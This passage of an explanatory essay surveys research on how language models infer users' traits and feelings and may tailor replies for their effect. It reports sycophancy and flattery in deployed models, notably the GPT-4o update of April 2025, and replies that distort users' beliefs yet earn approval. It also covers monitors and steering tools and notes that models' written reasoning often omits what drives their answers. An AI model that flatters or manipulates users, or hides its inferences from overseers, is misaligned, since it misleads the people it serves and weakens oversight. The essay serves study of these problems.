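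This result separates the three readings better than the simulations do. A string of farewells is unlikely to please someone who is still typing or to earn a heart, so the farewells look like a learned habit that the reward model had scored highly. The result isn't conclusive, because a model that seeks approval but predicts it badly might do the same. It also applies only to the farewells. The extra hearts in conversations about relationships could have another explanation, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether the model singled out susceptible users.

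Real users can also give high ratings to replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

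Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and thanked Claude for showing them the truth. Most of them expressed continued belief and no regret, so a developer who relied on their ratings would not notice the problem. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

This is evidence of an incentive in real ratings, not of an aim that Claude has learned. It also comes only from people who chose to give a rating, who may not be typical. About one conversation in 300 in the study showed signs of severe vulnerability, which gives a rough idea of how common vulnerable users are. That is well below the 2% in the simulations, and a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily reward bad advice.

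### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was too agreeable. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model overly supportive and disingenuous.

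The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

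User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it despite the testers' concerns. A tendency among users to approve of flattery could therefore have affected both the training and the check that was supposed to catch its results.

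The case fits the experiments but doesn't prove that training on ratings produces sycophancy, although it is often cited as proof. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the ratings had likely amplified the change. Neither account reports a comparison in which the company removed only the ratings.

The case provides even less evidence about what the model was aiming at. OpenAI wrote that the update "aimed to please the user", but the accounts describe only behavior, with no evidence from the model's activations or from tests that changed the effects of its replies. That behavior included fueling anger and reinforcing negative emotions, which fits poorly with a preference for users to be happy. It fits better with a preference for users to feel that they are right, but a preference for approval or a habit of agreeing would explain it equally well. The accounts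 also don't mention whether the model treated susceptible users differently from others.

OpenAI mitigated much of the problem within days by changing the system prompt, before the full withdrawal. So an instruction could at least partly override whatever the model had learned. This doesn't distinguish between the readings either, since an instruction can override a preference as well as a habit.

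### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Researchers can also ask a model directly which outcomes it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

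They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers in which a preferred outcome has a higher number. Because a model's answers vary, they gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If the kayak had an average utility of 1, a $10 bill had 0, and both had a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. The researchers adjust the utilities and variances to match the observed choices as closely as possible, then check whether the fitted utilities predict choices that they left out of the fitting.

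The predictions were better for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. In response to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

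### Objections about consistency and framing

One objection is that some of the consistency comes from how the researchers process the answers. Even leading models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the outcomes, so picking "A" both times counts as a 50–50 preference. They argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference this way.

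When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The bias toward "A" therefore appeared near the point where its preference changed, as it should if the model was close to indifferent. Averaging over both orders also made the utilities fit better for many models. But a model that couldn't compare two outcomes at all might also answer "A" both times, and the average would look the same. To rule that out, researchers would need to vary one option along a scale, like the dollar amounts, in every comparison.

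The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabeled the options or placed long software logs before the questions. They also varied the question, for example between "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" These checks make it unlikely that the rankings depend on a particular wording. But in every variation the model still compares two descriptions, and a model could rank descriptions consistently without using that ranking when it writes to a user. The museum question is closer to ordinary conversation, but there too the model only names what it would choose.

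A consistent ranking may also reflect a role the model is playing. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The model could evidently produce different rankings for different characters, so its default answers might likewise describe what a helpful assistant would prefer. Those preferences would still matter if the model plays the same role when it replies to users, but the forced choices alone don't show that it does.

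### A choice test about the user's mind

The example outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues list don't include any beliefs or feelings of the person talking to the model. The closest part of their work compares how much models value the wellbeing of different individuals, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These comparisons concern people in general, and wellbeing over several years is very different from what a user feels after reading a reply.

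Their method could be adapted to the woman waiting for her biopsy result. Each option would describe the end of a conversation with her, in which she is calm or frightened, gives a thumbs-up or doesn't, and has received a soothing reply or a plain one. That makes eight outcomes and 28 pairs. Researchers could fit

U = a × calm + b × thumbs-up + c × soothing

where each word stands for 1 if it is true of the outcome and 0 if it isn't. The three weights correspond to the three readings of a trained model. Suppose a is 1.2, b is 0.1 and c is 0.3. The model would then prefer that she end up calm after a plain reply without giving a thumbs-up (1.2) than that she stay frightened after a soothing reply and give one (0.4). A model with a large c and a small a would care about soothing her but not about whether it worked.

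A positive value for a would not be surprising, since almost any text about kindness implies that calm is better than fear. The test would be more informative if it also varied whether she has an accurate idea of her chances, to measure how much accuracy the model would give up for her to be calm. It could also include beliefs with no obvious moral value, such as whether she comes away thinking that the model is clever. Repeating the questions about a stranger would show whether the preference is specific to the user or applies to everyone.

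The weights would then have to predict what the model does in conversation. Researchers could give the model two draft replies to the woman, report how similar patients had reacted to each, and have it send one. The soothing draft would have calmed those patients in some trials and frightened them in others. The woman would ask only what happens to the sample in the laboratory, so her request wouldn't include being calmed. If the model kept sending whichever draft had calmed people, even when it was less accurate, its choices would be hard to explain without a preference about how she feels.

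## Monitoring and controlling what a model infers about its user

Users rarely find out what a model has inferred about them, because they see only its replies. Chen and colleagues built their TalkTuner dashboard to show users these inferences, and tested it with the same 19 people whose conversations they used to check the probes.

### A dashboard for the user

TalkTuner adds a panel beside the chat window. For age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, it shows the category the probes rate most likely and the probe's confidence from 0 to 100%, which may differ from the model's own. Every trait starts as "unknown", and the readings change as the conversation goes on. The user can also "pin" a trait, for example by setting "male" to 100%. The software then steers the model's activations toward that category, and the model answers again.

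The participants had three tasks: choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window for one task, the panel without controls for another and the full dashboard for the third, thinking aloud as they worked.

The readings improved as the conversation went on, but across all turns they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Readings that were wrong about the user could still be accurate about the model. The researchers saw several cases in which the model's behavior matched an incorrect reading. One man, for example, got suggestions for dresses while the panel showed him as female.

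Participants used the controls to find biases that the researchers hadn't expected. One asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives and, after setting his socioeconomic status toward "low", got one for 8 days. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers as a "male" user, said she was sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

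Most participants liked the dashboard, and the average rating for wanting to see the user model was 6.1 on a seven-point scale. But five were uncomfortable seeing the model's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy, some because advertisers might use the information.

Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so other people might react differently. A single session also can't show whether anyone would still look at the panel after a month. The study measured attitudes rather than decisions, so we don't know whether the dashboard helped people get better advice or resist bad advice.

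The panel also covers only traits. Extending it to mental states would raise a new problem, because seeing the display could change the user's mental state. For example, a woman waiting for a biopsy result might become more frightened if she saw the word "frightened" next to her message.

### Holding the model to what the user has said

Users can correct a wrong inference only if they notice it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether steering could instead make a model stick to what users had already said about themselves. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user either opened with a statement such as "I am a 16-year-old" or gave no personal information, then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. In some conversations, these topics fit a stereotype of a group.

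They trained their probes only on the opening messages, with an extra category for "no information". This avoids a weakness of the TalkTuner data, in which the invented users mostly revealed their traits through stereotypes.

The stereotypes had large effects on the three open models tested. When users hadn't stated their race, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral interests. Stating a trait helped, but when a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B still got their gender wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

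Steering toward the stated identity largely fixed this. The researchers had the models complete a sentence about the user's trait at the end of the conversation. For every group, the stated group was the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations. This test favors the method because the probes were trained on activations at the end of the same sentence. The models also mentioned the stated group more often when answering ordinary requests, which is better evidence. When the steering was too strong, the answer broke down into just the group's name.

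Steering toward "no information" didn't work. Answers to ordinary requests, such as a story about the user at a festival from their culture, mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. One possible reason is that the probe learned this category from greetings like "Hello, I want to ask you some questions," so its direction may represent a conversation that has just begun. In that case, adding the vector wouldn't remove what the model had inferred from six rounds of conversation about food and hobbies.

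### Removing an inference

Yan, Wu and Le tried deletion in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write each dialogue in two matched versions. In the cued version, each of the user's five turns hinted at race, gender or age through details such as a food, a hobby or a slang expression, but never named the trait. The neutral version kept the same topics and replaced the hints with filler. Both ended with the same request for five movie recommendations. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios for each of nine groups and ran them on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

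They then compared the activations at the last token of the request:

ΔA = A(cued, x) − A(neutral, x)

s = ‖ΔA‖ / ‖A(x)‖

Here x is the request, A(cued, x) and A(neutral, x) are one layer's activations after the two dialogues, and A(x) is the same layer's activations after the request alone. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. In a toy model with two activations, a contrast ΔA of (3, 4) has length 5, so if A(x) has length 10, s is 0.5. The researchers averaged s over the layers that mattered most for the cue's effect.

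The contrast was larger in dialogues where the recommendations changed more, as measured by how much the movies' plot summaries differed between the two versions. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B and ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 for Black cues across the five models. For White cues, which didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, the correlation never exceeded 0.34.

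Computing s requires a neutral twin of the conversation, which a real user's conversation doesn't have, and this seriously limits its use as a monitor. It also measures only the size of a difference, which may reflect the topic more than any conclusion about the user. If someone mentions K-pop and gets a Korean movie recommendation, the model may simply be staying on the subject. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, and they don't claim that the models infer a user's identity first.

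When dialogues contained cues to two traits, the change in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes that the same cues caused separately. For example, if race cues alone caused a change of 0.20 and gender cues 0.10, both together would cause a change of roughly 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30. An auditor who tested one trait at a time and added up the results would overestimate the combined effect. The activations combined more simply. In Llama, the contrast for race and gender together was roughly 0.84 times the race contrast plus 0.80 times the gender contrast. It isn't clear why the combined change in recommendations is smaller than the sum, though one possible reason is that a list of only five movies has limited room for two sets of associations.

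To remove a trait's influence, the researchers averaged its contrast over many dialogues, subtracted any overlap with the other trait, and scaled the result to a vector v of length 1. They then changed the activations h while the model was answering:

h′ = h − α (v · h) v

At α = 1, this removes exactly the part of h that lies along v. The researchers went up to α = 5, which turns a component of 1 into −4, so their largest effects came from pushing h strongly in the opposite direction rather than from removing the component.

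At that strength, the share of Qwen3-8B's recommendations associated with the user's race fell by 0.128, or about two-thirds of a movie per list, in dialogues that also contained age cues. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. The intervention also worked better than an instruction to ignore demographics, moving Qwen's recommendations up to 9.2 times as far. This ratio is large partly because the instruction barely moved them. In Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations toward the stereotype. The intervention reduced general ability only slightly, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

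### Why selective removal often fails

Removing one trait's influence without disturbing the other was much harder. Yan and colleagues tried 18 combinations of model, pair of traits and trait to remove. Movies associated with the target trait became significantly less common in seven, and the other trait's share stayed the same in only three of those seven. The clearest success was in Mistral, where the share of gender-associated movies fell by 0.169 and the share of race-associated movies changed by 0.004. In Qwen, by contrast, an attempt to remove race lowered the race share by 0.130 and the age share by 0.104.

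Averaging is part of the problem, because the averaged vector v keeps only what the dialogues have in common and misses most of how a particular conversation represents the trait. A dialogue's own single-trait contrasts explained its combined contrast fairly well, with an average fit of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Contrasts from a different dialogue about the same traits gave a fit of about 0.10.

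A trait may also occupy many directions in the activations, and deleting one leaves the others in place. Traits also overlap, and when Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute, many answers about others changed. The model may also recover the information from unedited layers, as may have happened when Choi and colleagues edited a single layer. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still read the trait after the removal.

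### What a monitor for targeting would need

Even a perfect readout of traits would not detect targeting, because targeting depends on effect prediction and the choice that follows from it. A monitor for it would need three parts:

1. a reading of the mental state that the model attributes to the user, before and after a reply
2. a reading of the change that the model predicts for each reply it might give
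3. a test of whether the choice of reply depends on that prediction

Suppose the monitor reads the biopsy patient's fear as 0.7. It finds that the model predicts a fear of 0.4 after a soothing draft and 0.6 after a plain one, and that the model is three times as likely to write the soothing draft. The model may be choosing that draft because it predicts less fear, or it may be following the rule "soothe frightened people". To test this, the monitor edits the activations to swap the two predictions, leaving the conversation and the current reading of 0.7 unchanged. If the plain draft is now more likely than the soothing one, the choice depended on the prediction. If the odds stay at three to one, either the model follows a rule or the monitor has found the wrong activations. A random edit of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the odds.

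This edit resembles the one used to define an instrumental control incentive, which also varies a decision's effect on one variable while holding everything else fixed. But that definition applies to optimal policies in a known causal diagram, and nobody has such a diagram for a chat model, whose replies may not be optimal for any objective.

Only some of the pieces exist:

| Part of the monitor | What exists | What is missing |
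|---|---|---|
| User's mental state | Probes for beliefs in small models, and directions for the other speaker's emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A reading that holds up over a real conversation and changes after the model's own replies |
| Predicted effect | Separate programs that estimate how persuasive a reply will be | A reading of the chat model's own prediction |
| Dependence of the choice | Steering, with random edits for comparison | The same test applied to predicted effects |

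Until the missing pieces exist, developers could use a cruder check. A separate program could estimate how much each reply a model sends would change the user's beliefs, and do the same for other drafts the model might have written. If the sent replies consistently change beliefs more than the drafts, something in the model or its training favors persuasion. The check couldn't distinguish a model that predicts its effects on users from one that has learned a persuasive habit, though the difference may not matter much to the user.

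The model's written reasoning is a weak signal, though reading it would be even easier. Zhong and colleagues found that recent frontier models seldom mention the user in their reasoning, even when the user's identity changes their answers. Asking the model directly doesn't help much either. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions like "What is my race?" to conversations they had built, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers, even in conversations where probes detected that group almost every time.

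A developer therefore can't rule something out just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. An explicit plan in the reasoning to frighten the user would still be worth investigating.

### Taking the reward out of influence

Developers could also try to prevent targeting in training. Filters on feedback data missed some of the subtler ways of influencing users, so it may be safer to change what training rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what state they should be in and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

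A path-specific objective gives the system no credit for reward it earns by changing the delicate state. Training calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would under a default action. In an invented example, the biopsy patient's rating of a reply is its usefulness plus her calm, where calm is 1 minus her fear. A default reply would leave her fear at 0.7, so training counts her calm as 0.3 for every reply.

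| Draft | Usefulness | Fear afterwards | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

Ordinary training favors the soothing draft because it calms her. The path-specific objective gives both drafts the same credit for her calm, so the plain one scores higher.

The resulting system can still respond to the delicate state. In a small demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point for taking the long route and 10 for the short one, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent with ordinary training pushes the person, while one with a path-specific objective takes the long route but will use the short one if the person has fallen in by accident.

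Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender and treated the users' preferences as delicate. The preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition the researchers call stability. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies path-specific objectives to deception in two simple games, and also tests a "shield" that replaces an unsafe policy with a safe one. None of these tests involved a chat model.

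Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, count influence as a cost whether or not the system had an incentive to exert it. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then train that recommender to maximize

r(u) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uᴺ)

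Here r measures how well the chosen items fit a set of preferences. The user's current preferences are u, their initial preferences are u₀, and uᴺ are the "natural" preferences they would have developed without the recommender's influence. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the fit with u₀ and uᴺ counts. A recommender that shifts a user's interest from cooking to gambling scores well on the first term but badly on the others.

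In simulation, the penalty worked as intended. The score for initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the score for natural preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57. Engagement, the first term, fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that the paper calls slight but a company might not accept. These figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. When the recommender instead trained on the learned model of users, the penalty still helped, but the unpenalized recommender looked much safer under that model than it was. This error couldn't be found by checking against real people's true preferences, because nobody can observe them directly.

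### What would have happened anyway

Both methods depend on knowing how the user's mind would have changed without the influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming some rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare the user with one who had access to all content and could take it all in. Because no such user exists, they use one who receives random recommendations.

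None of this carries over easily to conversation, where what counts as influence depends largely on the default reply the developer chooses. A random reply to a frightened woman would be cruel or meaningless. If the default is silence, her fear may grow, and almost any comforting answer counts as influence. If the default is what a good nurse would say, the model can, without penalty, calm her as much as the nurse would. Freezing her beliefs would avoid the choice of default, but under the same method a tutoring system would get no reward for teaching a student that the capital of California is Sacramento.

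*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight objectives for systems whose users can change, including one based on natural change, meaning how users would change without the system. It concludes that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A system with the natural-change objective would not aim to help people improve more than they would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

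### The costs of control and of monitoring

Removing user models would also remove adaptations that most people want. Hints that the user was a child changed the recommendations of all five models that Yan and colleagues tested, and some of that change may protect children. Partly for this reason, they present their method as a way to diagnose causes, not as something ready to deploy. A model also has to recognize a student's misunderstanding to teach well and a user's distress to respond carefully. Selective removal does not reliably avoid this problem, since an edit meant to suppress racial stereotypes could also make a model less careful about age.

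Monitoring has its own risks. A readout turns a passing inference into a record that someone can store, sell or demand. A lender would be interested in a list of users whom a model takes to be poor, and a list of those who seem frightened or easily led would be even more useful to a fraudster. Someone could also run Yan and colleagues' edit in reverse to strengthen a stereotype, and the researchers decided not to release their cue templates. A dashboard that shows readings only to the user and then deletes them carries less risk of misused records than a central log. A monitor for targeting has to inform someone other than the user, but it could report only whether the choice of reply depended on a predicted effect, without recording what it read about the person.

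### Would a fully informed user endorse it?

A monitor could show that a model chose its words for their effect on the user, but someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Choi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Under this rule, quoting prices in euros to a French user is fine, but hiding direct flights from a poorer traveler is not. The rule also allows some stereotyping, since the man who got suggestions for dresses would have welcomed conventional advice for men.

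It also handles some cases of influence better than users' own ratings do. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy content, but whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see it. Training on ratings would reward this influence because Bob approves afterwards. But if the conspiracy theories are false, a fully informed Bob would know that and presumably wouldn't endorse having come to believe them.

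In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her does, and eventually she is content with her diet and approves of how she got there. She may know all the facts about nutrition at both times and simply care less about her health at the end, so information doesn't settle the case. Alice would have been horrified at the start by the change she is later grateful for, and the rule gives no way to choose between her two judgments.

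One answer is to require the approval of both. Carroll and colleagues formalize a similar idea, under which a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that could result would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. That would protect Alice. But it would also let a therapy patient who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought veto changing them, even if he would later be glad to have lost them. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy.

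The rule also fits children poorly. A ten-year-old may resent an answer that leaves out the details of a murder, and a fully informed ten-year-old is hard to imagine, since the answer suits her largely because she doesn't yet know or understand certain things. A parent's judgment is probably a better guide.

For adults, the rule works best when the model's influence concerns facts and people can say in advance how they want a model to treat them. The biopsy patient could say before the conversation whether she wants comfort or the numbers first, and a model that followed her wishes would be easy to defend even if it chose every word for its effect on her. But a user's endorsement covers only the effects on that user. A man who wants to frighten his former wife into giving up the house might, with full information, endorse a model that adapted its advice perfectly to him.
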